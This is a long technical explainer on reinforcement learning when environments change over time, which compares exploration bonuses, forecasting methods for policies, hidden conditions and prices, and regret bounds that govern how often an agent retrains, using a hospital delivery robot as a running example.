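To see why noise lowers the bonus, compare two robots on the same route, one with clean rewards and one with noisy rewards. The first robot could add random numbers to its readings and then decide as the second would. It can therefore do at least as well, so its bonus is at least as high. This holds however the hidden reward changes, as long as the noise is additive and independent from trip to trip.

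Higher volatility raises the bonus because it spreads out the robot's next estimate, and the robot can stay if that estimate is high or retire if it is low. Suppose the salary is 5. If the estimate after one trip is equally likely to be 4 or 6, the robot can retire if it is 4 and stay if it is 6, so it expects 5.5 on average. If the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 8, it expects 6.5. Higher volatility also leaves more uncertainty after each trip, so the robot can still learn from later trips.

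### The CAUSE formula

Finding the break-even salary takes a long numerical calculation. Piray therefore derived an approximate formula called Cause-Aware Uncertainty-Sensitive Exploration, or CAUSE:

index = m + c(P + v)A

A = S / √(1 + φ(P + v)S²)

S = 2 / [(ln D + 1 − γ)(1 + √(1 + φs))]

D = ½(1 + √(1 + φvS₀²))

Here φ is π/8, and S₀ is the value S would have with no volatility. The derivation treats good rewards at every future step as if they had already happened, and calculates what the robot should then believe about the route. The bonus is the resulting upward shift in that belief.

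P + v measures how much better the route might be than its estimate. S measures how strongly the route's present value affects future rewards. Noise reduces S because it makes rewards depend less on the route's true value. Volatility also reduces S, through D, because the route's present value is less useful for predicting the distant future. This partly offsets the increase in P + v from volatility. A γ closer to 1 raises S because the robot has longer to use what it learns. The constant c scales the whole bonus, and Piray keeps it at ½.

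The table compares the bonuses on two routes with v = 4 and γ = 0.95. The first two rows hold P + v equal. The last two use the value P + v settles at when the robot takes that route on every trip.

| P + v | Noise s | UCB bonus (c = 2) | CAUSE bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 6.0 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 900 | 6.0 | 0.65 |
| 8.3 | 9 | 5.8 | 1.07 |
| 62 | 900 | 15.8 | 3.75 |

When the robot is equally uncertain about both routes, CAUSE gives the noisy one a 43% smaller bonus, while UCB gives both the same bonus. But noise also leaves the robot more uncertain, and once its uncertainty about each route settles, CAUSE gives the noisy route the larger bonus. The theorem therefore implies that the same amount of uncertainty justifies a smaller bonus when readings are noisier, not that a robot should always explore noisy options less.

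### How much does it help?

Piray simulated agents choosing among four options for 200 steps, with 1,000 runs per condition, and measured dynamic regret, the reward lost relative to the best choices, with early losses counting most. In the mixed case, volatility (v) was 1 or 4 and noise (s) was 9 or 25. In the noise-dominated case, all four options had v = 4, while two had s = 9 and two had s = 900. In the volatility-dominated case, all four options had s = 25, while two had v = 1 and two had v = 100.

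| Discounted regret | Mixed | Noise-dominated | Volatility-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Thompson sampling | 57 | 105 | 142 |
| UCB, c = 2 | 47 | 100 | 139 |
| UCB, c = 1 | 41 | 82 | 105 |
| UCB, c = 0.5 | 44 | 79 | 119 |
| Gittins index | 43 | 74 | 125 |
| Whittle index | 39 | 75 | 107 |
| CAUSE | 39 | 74 | 103 |

An agent that never explored lost about three times as much as CAUSE when volatility dominated. But when noise dominated, it did better than both Thompson sampling and UCB at its standard setting of c = 2, because those two kept returning to options that gave them little information.

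However, much of CAUSE's lead over UCB comes from the size of its bonus. With c = 1, UCB ties with CAUSE in the mixed and volatility-dominated cases. In the noise-dominated case, UCB does best with c = 0.5, which closes about four-fifths of the gap and leaves UCB with 6% more regret than CAUSE. CAUSE's advantage is that one setting works in all three cases, whereas UCB needs a different c when noise dominates.

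The Gittins index is the break-even salary from the retirement problem, calculated numerically. Choosing the option with the highest Gittins index is optimal if options stay unchanged while the agent isn't using them. That assumption fails here because every option keeps drifting, and the Gittins index did worst relative to CAUSE where the drift was fastest. The Whittle index is designed for drifting options. It is the payment that would make the agent indifferent between using an option and leaving it alone for one step, during which the option continues to change.

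With 8, 12 or 16 options, CAUSE only matches these numerical indices. With 16 options in the volatility-dominated case, regret was 322 for CAUSE and 314 for the Whittle index, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage over them is that it needs only a formula. For two options, Piray could compute the optimal policy, and CAUSE was statistically indistinguishable from it in all six set-ups. UCB, Thompson sampling and a related method did 10% to 47% worse than the optimum.

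In all these comparisons, the agents knew the true volatility (v) and noise (s) of every option. A further experiment used agents that had to estimate both, as in the joint model of Piray and Daw. A noise-blind agent, which mistook noise for volatility, explored the high-noise options 2.6 times as often as the intact agent, an increase of about 3.5 percentage points. A robot that mistakes a crowded corridor for a changing one would therefore waste trips on it.

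CAUSE also assumes that rewards drift as a Gaussian random walk, in which each change is normally distributed and adds to the previous ones. It is an open question whether the formula can be extended to sudden jumps, such as those caused by an oil spill.

### When change makes exploring pointless

Exploring is useful when route values follow a random walk, because the changes last. If a route improves today, its new value is still the best guess for tomorrow, so the robot can use what it discovers. In some other environments, a discovery is out of date before the robot can use it, so exploring has no value.

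*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the environment changes constantly but exploring has no value. A coin flip before every round decides whether two options pay off with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3 and 0.4. Nothing learned in one round helps in the next, so the best policy is to always take the first option, which earns 0.35 per round on average. Thompson sampling splits its choices between the two and earns 0.325.

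Thompson sampling has this weakness more generally. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) argue in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* that it fails under change because it ignores how quickly information stops being useful. Their alternative, predictive sampling, gives less priority to information that will soon be out of date, and beat Thompson sampling in every changing environment they simulated. In Piray's simulations the gain was small, with regret of 55 against 57 for Thompson sampling in the mixed case. The random walk in those simulations is a limiting case that predictive sampling's performance guarantee doesn't cover.

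Song and colleagues go further with future information-directed sampling, an algorithm that weighs the reward an option should bring now against what its outcome would reveal about which options will be best later. In one test, six options were available for 100 rounds, and their rewards changed halfway through. The sixth option was never the best in the first half, but its average reward revealed which option would be best in the second. Thompson sampling does not seek out this kind of information. The new algorithm explored the sixth option, which lost it some reward early on, and then found the best option almost immediately after the change.

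The delivery robot might similarly take a slow route past the maintenance office to find out which corridor will close next month. This would be anticipatory adaptation by exploration, but the robot has to know beforehand that the office has this information. Song and colleagues assume that the agent starts with the correct probabilities for how the environment might change, or has examples of past environments to learn from.

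### A bonus that returns after a shift

In full reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit, an action affects the next state as well as the immediate reward, so the agent has to judge actions by their long-term results. To do this, Q-learning stores an estimate of the total future reward for each state-action pair. A common version adds an exploration bonus proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of times the agent has tried that pair.

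But k never goes down. After 10,000 tries, the bonus is 1% of its original size, and it stays that small even if the floor becomes slippery the next day. The agent is then most confident about the places where it has the most outdated experience.

Density-QUCB (DQUCB) tries to fix this with a transition density, p, which is an estimate of how likely the next state was, given the previous state and the action. The algorithm fits this estimate to the latest 100 transitions and divides the bonus by it:

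bonus ∝ 1 / (p√k)

When the robot brakes and stops where it usually does, p is high and the bonus stays small, but p is low if the robot slides into the next corridor. A fall in p from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the bonus nine times as large, so the agent starts exploring again. It can therefore respond to unusual movements before its rewards fall.

The test of DQUCB used Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to cross ice without falling into holes. The chance of slipping sideways rose from 0 to one half after 20,000 episodes, and to two thirds after 40,000. Total regret over 60,000 episodes was 5,954 for DQUCB and 8,951 for ordinary Q-learning with a bonus. The two were level until the first shift, after which DQUCB had about two thirds less regret. The benefit depended on the density estimate, and vanished when the estimate used a window of one transition instead of 100.

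DQUCB also did better in a simulation of sending COVID-19 patients to 40 Texas hospitals, which used real patient numbers from US government data from 2020 to 2024. Halfway through the 1,274 days, an artificial shift changed how the simulation carried patients over from one day to the next. After the shift, DQUCB had lower regret than a version without shift detection.

DQUCB does not separate volatility from noise. Suppose a stretch of floor is so uneven that a robot is always equally likely to end up in any of four cells. Even a perfect estimate of the likelihood p is 0.25, so after the same number of visits the bonus is four times as large as on a floor where the robot always lands in the same cell. Noise therefore increases exploration, the opposite of what Piray's theorem recommends. The proof for DQUCB avoids this problem by treating p as a ratio that equals 1 whenever nothing has changed,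 but the likelihood that the algorithm computes can be below 1 even when nothing has changed.

A further weakness is that the learning rate also falls with k. In a task with 100 steps per episode, it drops to 1% after 10,000 visits. A shift raises the bonus but not the learning rate, so the agent may return to a changed place and still learn slowly from what it finds.

### A critic that reports its own uncertainty

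Counting visits is impractical for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for such tasks, uses two neural networks, the policy and a critic that predicts the total future reward from each state. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted.

Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-Stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, address two problems that PPO has when conditions keep changing. Its exploration isn't directed at what has changed, and its critic gradually loses plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as more of its units stop responding. Their algorithm, EPPO, replaces the critic's single prediction with four numbers, ω, ν, α and β. The predicted value is ω, and the other three give two kinds of uncertainty:

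aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / [ν(α − 1)]

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so ν acts like a count of relevant evidence. With β = 8, α = 3 and ν = 4, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1.

EPPO uses this uncertainty as an exploration bonus. It adds κ standard deviations to its estimate of how much better an action was than expected, which favours actions whose value is uncertain. The training method also helps to preserve plasticity. According to the project page, *EPPO* (2025), it damps updates when the critic's error is very large, which prevents the extreme weight changes that leave units inactive. A change-point learner does the opposite and learns fastest from its largest errors. EPPO learns somewhat more slowly after a surprise so that the critic can still learn after many changes.

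The experiments used a simulated four-legged "ant" and two-legged "cheetah". In one set, the floor's friction changed every 500,000 steps across 15 levels. In the other, selected joints lost their strength 25% at a time until they were paralysed, then recovered it in the same way. The agents received no signal when a change occurred. The table shows average reward over all of training, using the better of EPPO's two ways of calculating the bonus.

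| | Changing friction | Weakening joints |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,406 | 2,133 |
| EPPO without the bonus | 2,658 | 2,643 |
| EPPO with the bonus | 2,962 | 2,828 |

EPPO also beat two methods designed only to preserve plasticity and one designed only to improve exploration. The new critic accounted for nearly half of the gain over PPO when friction changed and almost three quarters when joints weakened, and the bonus accounted for the rest. But when both of the ant's back legs weakened, EPPO did slightly better without the bonus. The experimenters also tuned κ separately for each set-up, which a robot facing an unknown change couldn't do.

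EPPO comes closer than DQUCB to separating kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't use the separation when it explores. Its exploration bonus depends on the total variance of the critic's prediction, the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. In the example above, that total is 5, of which 4 is noise. As evidence accumulates and ν grows, the share due to noise rises towards 100%. The epistemic part doesn't measure volatility either, since it may rise after the floor changes but can also be high because the robot has never visited that part of the floor.

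The simulator's rewards contained no random noise, so the experiments don't show how much exploration the bonus would waste on noise. On a real floor, grit and damp patches could make the rewards noisy, and the bonus could keep sending the robot back to places where it has nothing left to learn.

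## Can an agent train for the environment it expects next?

An exploration bonus helps an agent find out what has already changed. If the change follows a pattern, the agent can also prepare for conditions it hasn't met yet.

To train for the environment it expects next, an agent needs a forecast. The simplest option is to forecast its own performance. Other methods forecast the hidden conditions behind that performance, or outside quantities such as network bandwidth and share prices. The choice of what to forecast largely determines what goes wrong when the forecast is bad.

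### Extrapolating a policy's performance

Prognosticator, the algorithm of Chandak and colleagues, predicts the total reward that a candidate policy would earn in a future episode. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a day of deliveries. The algorithm doesn't predict features of the environment, such as floors or friction.

The algorithm first uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate policy would have done in each past episode, when the robot was following a different policy. Suppose the old policy took the pharmacy corner slowly half the time, and the candidate would do so 80% of the time. On one trip the robot went slowly and earned 6 points. The candidate is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely to go slowly, so those 6 points count as 9.6. On another trip the robot went fast and earned 1 point. The candidate is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely to go fast, so that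 point counts as 0.4. The average of 9.6 and 0.4 is 5, which is what the candidate would earn on average (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1).

When an episode contains many decisions, the ratios multiply:

estimate for one episode = Σₜ (ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) γᵗ rₜ

Here ρ is the ratio for each decision, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The robot only has to store its actions, their probabilities and the rewards, so it needs no world model. But the products of the ratios can become extreme (twenty ratios of 1.6 multiply to about 12,000), so a few unusual episodes can dominate the estimates. The reweighting also assumes that the floor would have been the same whatever the robot did, so the method excludes change that the agent causes.

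The algorithm then fits a curve to the estimates and extends it. If the curve is a straight line fitted to five episodes' estimates, the forecast for the sixth episode is a weighted sum of those estimates, where episode i has weight 0.2 + 0.3(i − 3). The table applies these weights to two made-up policies.

| | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Forecast for ep. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
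| Weight | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Fast policy | 10 | 9.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Careful policy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The careful policy would have done worse than the fast one in every past episode, but it is forecast to do better because its results are improving while the fast policy's are declining. A method that averages past results, or favours recent ones, gives none of them a negative weight, so it could not rank the careful policy higher.

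Finally, the algorithm differentiates the forecast to find how to change the policy. The gradient of the forecast is the sum of the gradients of the five estimates, with the same weights as before. Because episode 1 has a weight of −0.4, a change that lowers the policy's estimate for that episode by one point raises the forecast by 0.4, if the other estimates stay the same. Doing worse on old data can therefore raise the forecast by making the upward trend steeper.

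Extrapolation also amplifies noise. If each estimate has an independent error with variance 1, their plain average has an error variance of 0.2, while the forecast for episode 6 has 1.1. Extending the line to episode 10 raises that to 5.1. The weights still add up to 1 in an unchanging environment, and Chandak and colleagues prove that the forecast is then correct on average if the episodes are independent. Even so, the forecast is noisier than an average would be, because the agent is fitting a trend that doesn't exist.

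In their experiments, Chandak and colleagues fitted sine and cosine waves, which can follow any smooth trend. They also rewarded the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, to maintain exploration and keep the importance ratios from becoming too extreme. The policy adapted slowly when this reward was too large and fitted the forecast too closely when the reward was too small.

They tested Prognosticator on three simulated tasks:

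- an insulin controller for a diabetic patient, whose body switched gradually back and forth between two sets of characteristics
- a recommender system for a user whose interests followed seasonal cycles
- an agent that had to reach a moving goal.

Of the two baselines, ONPG updated the policy from only the latest episode, and FTRL-PG gave all past episodes equal weight. When the environment did not change, FTRL-PG did best in the recommender and moving-goal tasks. As changes became faster, both baselines got worse quickly there, and Prognosticator declined less. In the insulin task, importance sampling was so noisy that basic Prognosticator did no better than FTRL-PG. A variant that gives more weight to episodes resembling the candidate policy's behaviour, which adds some bias, did well at every speed of change.

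The experiments favoured the method in two ways. Chandak and colleagues tried 2,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm and task and reported the best, but an agent facing an unknown future can't choose its settings this way. The patient and the user also changed in regular cycles, which sine waves fit well.

No task contained a sudden break, but the straight-line example shows how one would affect the forecasts. Suppose a policy earns 10 points per episode until an oil spill permanently cuts that to 2, and the robot fits its line to the latest five episodes. Its first forecast after the spill is 3.6, which is too high. The next three are −0.4, −2 and −1.2, which are too low because the line extends a single drop into a continuing decline. The forecast after those is 2. Chandak and colleagues suggest adding a test for breaks in the trend, but leave this for future work.

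### Forecasting hidden conditions

A sudden change can still be predictable. If cleaners wax a floor every Monday, grip drops sharply that day, but an agent that has learned the weekly pattern can prepare for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) proposed LILAC, an early method for anticipating such changes. LILAC assumes that a few hidden numbers, z, determine the dynamics and rewards of each episode. These numbers stay fixed during an episode and change between episodes according to a rule the agent can learn.

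In LILAC, one network infers z from a finished episode. It trains together with a decoder that reconstructs the episode's movements and rewards from z. A second network, with a memory of earlier episodes, predicts the next z, and the policy receives that prediction as an extra input. On a waxed floor, z might encode low grip, and the policy would already contain the right behaviour for it. LILAC can therefore switch behaviour just by changing z, whereas Prognosticator has to adjust its policy's parameters to prepare for a change.

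In simulations, LILAC far outperformed algorithms that did not account for change. Xie and colleagues expect its performance to remain strong even under fast change, but only if the shifts resemble earlier ones. If an oil spill fit no earlier pattern, the policy would use the wrong z for the whole episode, because LILAC infers the true value only after the episode ends.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) combines a forecast with evidence from the current episode, so the agent can correct the forecast while it acts. The method, FORL, deals with faulty sensors. In the hospital, for example, the positioning system might place the robot 3 metres too far north on Monday and 5 metres too far south on Tuesday. The error, or offset, stays the same all day, and the robot can't observe it directly. The floor and the robot's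 movements are unchanged.

FORL forecasts future offsets from past ones using Lag-Llama, a model pretrained on many time series, without further training. Lag-Llama returns many sampled offsets, and each implies a possible true position. A second model uses the robot's recent movements to work out where it could be. If a robot in a maze moves north three steps and hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. This rules out most of the maze but may leave several places. The second model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible examples, so it can propose all of these places. A constant offset doesn't affect it, because it uses only actions and changes in the readings.

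To combine the two, FORL picks the forecast sample that lies closest to any of the diffusion model's candidates, separately for each coordinate. Suppose the forecast samples put the robot 11, 13 and 14.5 metres along a corridor, and the candidates are at 5, 15 and 25 metres. FORL chooses 14.5. If the robot is actually at 25 metres, FORL can't find it, because it always returns one of the forecast samples. In the first few steps of an episode, before there are enough movements to interpret, FORL uses only the forecast.

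Ada and colleagues tested FORL on standard navigation and manipulation benchmarks, with offsets taken from five real-world time-series datasets. The table gives average scores, where 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert one. The method in the "forecast and denoising" column passes the forecast to a model designed to clean up corrupted readings.

| Task | Ignoring the offset | Forecast alone | Forecast and denoising | FORL |
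|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball, medium maze | 10.0 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 74.1 |
| Rolling ball, large maze | 3.5 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 38.8 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 16.1 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 75.1 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 18.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 6.0 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 34.6 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 13.8 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 21.3 |

Using the forecast alone was sometimes worse than making no correction, which the averages don't show. With offsets from one dataset, the agent moving the ball in the large maze scored 16.2 without any correction and 2.4 with the forecast alone, because it relied on a wrong position. FORL scored 42.9 with the same forecasts, so checking a forecast against what happens in the episode can make a poor forecast useful.

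Combining the two sources of information also works better than using either alone. The diffusion model alone, with no record of past offsets, scored about two and a half times as high as the uncorrected policy, and full FORL scored about twice as high as the diffusion model. FORL also kept its lead over the forecast alone when the offset changed every 50 steps within an episode. In the large maze, a policy trained specifically to withstand disturbed readings scored 2.8 on its own and 71.9 when FORL gave it a reasonable estimate of its position.

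FORL needs someone to reveal the true offsets from time to time so that it has a history to forecast from. It would also perform poorly on a slippery floor, because its diffusion model learned from movements on a normal one. If the robot slides an extra metre, the model may estimate the wrong position.

### Giving the policy a forecast as an input

When the changing quantity is visible and the agent can't influence it, the agent can receive a forecast along with its usual observations. Jabbari and colleagues did this for the video-streaming agent that lowers picture quality before bandwidth drops. With bandwidth forecasts for the next four time steps, the agent spent 11% of its time at the highest quality, compared with 3% for the version without forecasts. But its overall reward, which also counts stalls and jumps in quality, was only 1.7% higher.

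Part of the problem was how the agent received the forecasts. Its bandwidth input contained three past values, the current one and four forecasts, while its download speed input contained seven past values and the current one. The agent learned that the most useful bandwidth values were in the middle of the list, just after the current one. It seems to have treated the middle of the download speed list the same way, although those values were out of date. After a redesign gave all such inputs the same layout, the gain in reward over the original agent doubled to 3.4%, and average video quality rose by 9%. The redesign also added forecasts of download speed and delay and used a different forecasting model, so the new layout may not explain the whole improvement.

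Jabbari and colleagues gained more by leaving the trained policy unchanged and correcting its choices. Their system records which actions worked best when conditions changed from one category to another, such as from high to low traffic. It looks up the change that the forecast implies, and overrides the policy if another action's expected reward is at least 3% higher. This raised the reward by 25.7% for an agent that divides a mobile network's capacity among three kinds of traffic, and by 12.0% for one that schedules users on a large antenna array. However, the lookup may also have corrected mistakes unrelated to forecasting. For example, the antenna agent's badly designed reward sometimes led it to make poor choices.

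Categories provide some protection against forecast errors. If "high" bandwidth means 13.8 to 18.2 megabits per second, a forecast of 16 can be wrong by 2 in either direction without changing the decision. Near a boundary, though, a small error can change it.

*Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) added random errors to the solar and demand forecasts used by a battery controller. When the errors reached 30%, regret rose by only 3.75%. The controller replans at every step using the battery's true charge, so errors that average out to zero partly cancel. The experiment did not test forecasts that consistently overestimate solar output, whose errors would not cancel in this way.

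Forecast errors mattered more in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026), where agents learned to restore electricity after an outage using forecasts of renewable power. Separate agents trained with errors of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Larger errors slowed learning and lowered the reward, and even moderate ones made restoration less efficient. Unlike the battery controller, these agents had to learn from bad forecasts as well as act on them.

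Even perfect forecasts can be hard to use. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) study an agent that can see where every sequence of up to ℓ actions would lead before it acts. Finding the best policy is computationally manageable when ℓ = 1, but they prove that it is NP-hard when ℓ is 2 or more, however strongly the agent discounts the future, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The obvious approach of calculating a value for every forecast the agent might receive is impractical, because even 10 states and 2 actions allow 10⁴⁰ possible two-step forecasts.

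Pla and colleagues also give an algorithm that gets close to the best policy. It samples a manageable number of possible futures and solves the planning problem for them in advance. When a real forecast arrives, the agent combines it with the stored values, takes one action, and plans again with the next forecast. In a benchmark on storing wind-farm energy, this did substantially better than an earlier method that commits to a block of actions before using a new forecast. The rules of these environments never change, so the forecasts reveal only how chance events will turn out. An agent in a non-stationary environment would also have to predict how the odds of those events will change.

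### Trading on a forecast

*Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) presents FinPILOT, a method designed to adapt trading policies just before they act. FinPILOT forecasts prices rather than volatility, which in finance usually means how widely prices fluctuate and so mixes lasting change with noise. It allows for uncertainty by looking at how wrong its earlier forecasts were.

FinPILOT assumes that the agent's own trades are too small to move prices. A single price forecast then serves for every possible trade, and simple accounting gives the profit. Each day, the system goes through these steps:

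1. It forecasts prices for the next 50 days.
2. It creates several alternative futures by adding random errors, which match the size and correlations of the forecaster's past errors.
3. It calculates what the current policy would earn in each future, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise a risk-adjusted score.
4. It makes one day's trades and starts again the next day from the adjusted policy.

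The score is the average profit minus λ times the downside deviation, which measures how far profits fall below their average. Suppose four imagined futures have profits of 6, 4, 2 and −4. The average is 2, and only the last profit is below it, by 6. The downside deviation is √(36 / 4) = 3, so with λ = 0.1 the score is 1.7.

Go and colleagues applied this to policies from five learning algorithms that traded 28 large US shares or 22 currencies in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Returns rose in 28 of the 30 combinations of algorithm, market and year. The Sharpe ratio, which divides return by its variability, rose in 27. The table gives three-year averages for shares, including maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak).

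| Algorithm | Return, original policy | Return, FinPILOT | Drawdown, original policy | Drawdown, FinPILOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.4% | 23.6% | 9.9% | 12.4% |
| SAC | 13.8% | 16.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| A2C | 13.7% | 27.2% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| TD3 | 12.9% | 36.3% | 11.5% | 14.2% |
| DDPG | 10.8% | 36.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

The original policies were a weak baseline, since all five earned less than the 14.7% return from buying and holding the shares. FinPILOT earned more than that with every algorithm, but its drawdowns on shares also increased, despite the penalty for risk. On currencies, average returns rose and drawdowns fell for all five algorithms.

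Two standard optimisers that used the same forecasts to choose share portfolios directly earned only 9.0% and 6.3%, with drawdowns above 17%, so a good forecast isn't enough by itself. FinPILOT starts from a policy that already trades sensibly and changes it a little each day, which probably limits the damage when a forecast is wrong.

Go and colleagues also varied the quality of the forecasts while keeping everything else the same. They measured quality by R², the share of squared error that a forecast removes compared with assuming the recent average price change. They set R² to chosen values by using the real future prices to shrink or enlarge the forecaster's errors. With the weakest forecasts, adapting the policy didn't reliably help. At an R² of 0.025, the Sharpe ratio improved in 12 of 15 cases in each market, and at 0.05 it improved in all 15. The errors at 0.05 are only about 1.3%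 smaller than at 0.025, so small differences in accuracy can matter a lot. But such accuracy is hard to reach in finance, and unlike real forecasts, the artificial ones had the same R² for every asset and every day.

This experiment makes it more likely that the gains come from information in the forecasts and not just from extra training. It also suggests that the agent should adapt less when its forecasts are poor. FinPILOT uses a fixed step size, but Go and colleagues found that larger steps helped when forecasts were informative and hurt when they were weak, as they were for US shares in 2024.

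If market volatility rose suddenly, the penalty would understate the risk. The imagined errors in these tests came from the year before the test and didn't change afterwards, so the imagined futures would spread no wider than before. The experiments provide little evidence about a crash, since holding the shares throughout led to an average maximum drawdown of only 10%.

Bloch (2026), in *Anticipatory Reinforcement Learning*, proposes forecasting the whole distribution of future price paths, including their volatility and sudden jumps. The agent could then become more cautious before a turbulent period begins. The method summarises each path by its signature, a list of numbers. The first few record how far each price moved overall, and later ones record the order of events, such as whether one share rose before another. For five prices, Bloch's version has 781 numbers. The agent forecasts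 the average signature of future paths and multiplies it by learned weights to get an expected reward, without simulating thousands of separate paths.

Bloch proves that repeated updates of the agent's value estimates converge to a single answer, and that learning from the forecast average is less noisy than learning from individual outcomes. Bloch also proves that the error on new paths shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training paths, and that long forecasts remain stable if the model dampens errors faster than the real process amplifies them.

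These results depend on the forecast being right. An agent that learns from its own predictions avoids the noise in real outcomes, but it also misses the evidence that a prediction was wrong. Bloch addresses this with a consistency condition that requires the forecast signature to match the average signature of simulated paths. But the same model generates those paths, so it could satisfy the condition and still be wrong about the market. The stability proof also leaves out lasting bias in the model, which would create new errors as fast as the old ones died away.

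Bloch lists settings for an environment with sudden jumps but reports no experiments. The proofs don't show whether such an agent would predict a turbulent period or trade better than one that only reacts.

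## How often should an agent update its policy?

Forecasts go out of date, so an agent also has to decide when to retrain. Frequent updates keep the policy close to current conditions, but each one uses little new data and may fit noise. If the agent waits, it collects more data but acts on an old policy in the meantime.

### How much change can an agent keep up with?

Theorists describe the amount of change with a variation budget, which is the total change in rewards and dynamics over a period. If R is the average reward and P the probabilities of the next state, the budgets over a series of episodes are

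B_r = Σₖ max |Rₖ₊₁(s, a) − Rₖ(s, a)|

B_p = Σₖ max ‖Pₖ₊₁(· ∣ s, a) − Pₖ(· ∣ s, a)‖₁

Each maximum picks out the state and action with the largest change, and ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Suppose the chance of skidding at the pharmacy corner rises from 10% to 30%. The chance of a safe turn falls by the same 0.2, so the change uses 0.4 of the budget, whether the floor wears out overnight or over a year. But a floor that switches between the two conditions every week uses another 0.4 with each switch.

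*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies budgets like these to a finite set of states and actions. For control problems, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) instead adds up the distances between successive dynamics functions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a bound on dynamic regret requires some assumption about how often the world changes and by how much.

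*Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* shows how the budget enters such a bound. The agent estimates rewards and dynamics from its latest w episodes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term, the regret over K episodes from errors in those estimates is at most about

Bw + K/√w

where B combines the two budgets. Bw grows with the window because old data describe conditions that no longer hold. K/√w shrinks because more data average out the noise. The best window is proportional to (K/B)^(2/3), which makes the bound proportional to B^(1/3)K^(2/3). The table gives the simplified bound for 1,000 episodes.

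| Budget B | Best window w | Part from old data | Part from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 126 | 189 |
| 8 | 16 | 126 | 252 | 378 |
| 64 | 4 | 252 | 504 | 756 |

If the environment changes eight times as much, the agent should keep only a quarter as much data, and the bound doubles. In a volatile world, a short window serves the same purpose as a high learning rate. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) describes the same trade-off as a balance between forgetting the old environment and learning the new one.

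If the budget stays fixed as the number of episodes grows, the average regret per episode falls towards zero. But if the budget grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

The budget includes all change, even when it is predictable. For example, waxing a floor every week adds to the budget each time and raises the bound for an agent that relies on recent data, although an agent that knew the schedule might lose very little.

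*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) bounds the regret of an agent that receives forecasts of the dynamics for the next k steps, in environments that meet a technical condition. If the forecasts are exact, the bound is proportional to the total time T but falls exponentially as k increases. For example, if each extra step of foresight halved the bound, ten steps would cut it by a factor of about 1,000, and one further step would make up for doubling T. A forecast horizon proportional to log T is therefore enough for average regret to approach zero, however large the variation budget is.

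The bound grows linearly with forecast error. Distant forecasts are usually less accurate, but they still help as long as their errors grow more slowly than exponentially with distance. If the errors grow faster, looking further ahead can increase regret.

### Training while the world moves on

A floor keeps wearing while a robot trains, but much of the theory assumes that the environment changes only between episodes. Under that assumption, an agent can train for any length of time without its policy becoming outdated. *Tempo Adaptation* accounts for changes during training by measuring how the environment changes over clock time.

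Its example is a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving target, where each policy update takes a second. If the robot makes an attempt every second, it gets ten observations of the target and can predict the target's position well, but it has time for only one update between attempts. If it makes attempts at seconds 1, 4, 7 and 10, it has time for three updates between attempts, but it gets only four observations and has to predict further ahead.

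The proposed method, ProST, trains its policy in a forecast of the next environment until the next attempt. It chooses the training time that minimises an upper bound on dynamic regret. Longer training brings the policy closer to the best one for the forecast, but it also lengthens the gap between attempts, which makes the forecast less accurate. In a test of five training times, from 38 to 190 training steps per attempt, 152 steps gave close to the highest reward.

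The main experiments used a simulated swimmer, cheetah and hopper, whose rewards depended on moving in a direction that kept changing. The direction followed either a sine wave, at one of five speeds, or one of two real data series. Of the five methods tested, which included a version of Prognosticator, ProST had the highest final reward in 12 of the 15 sine-wave tests but only 2 of the 6 tests with real data.

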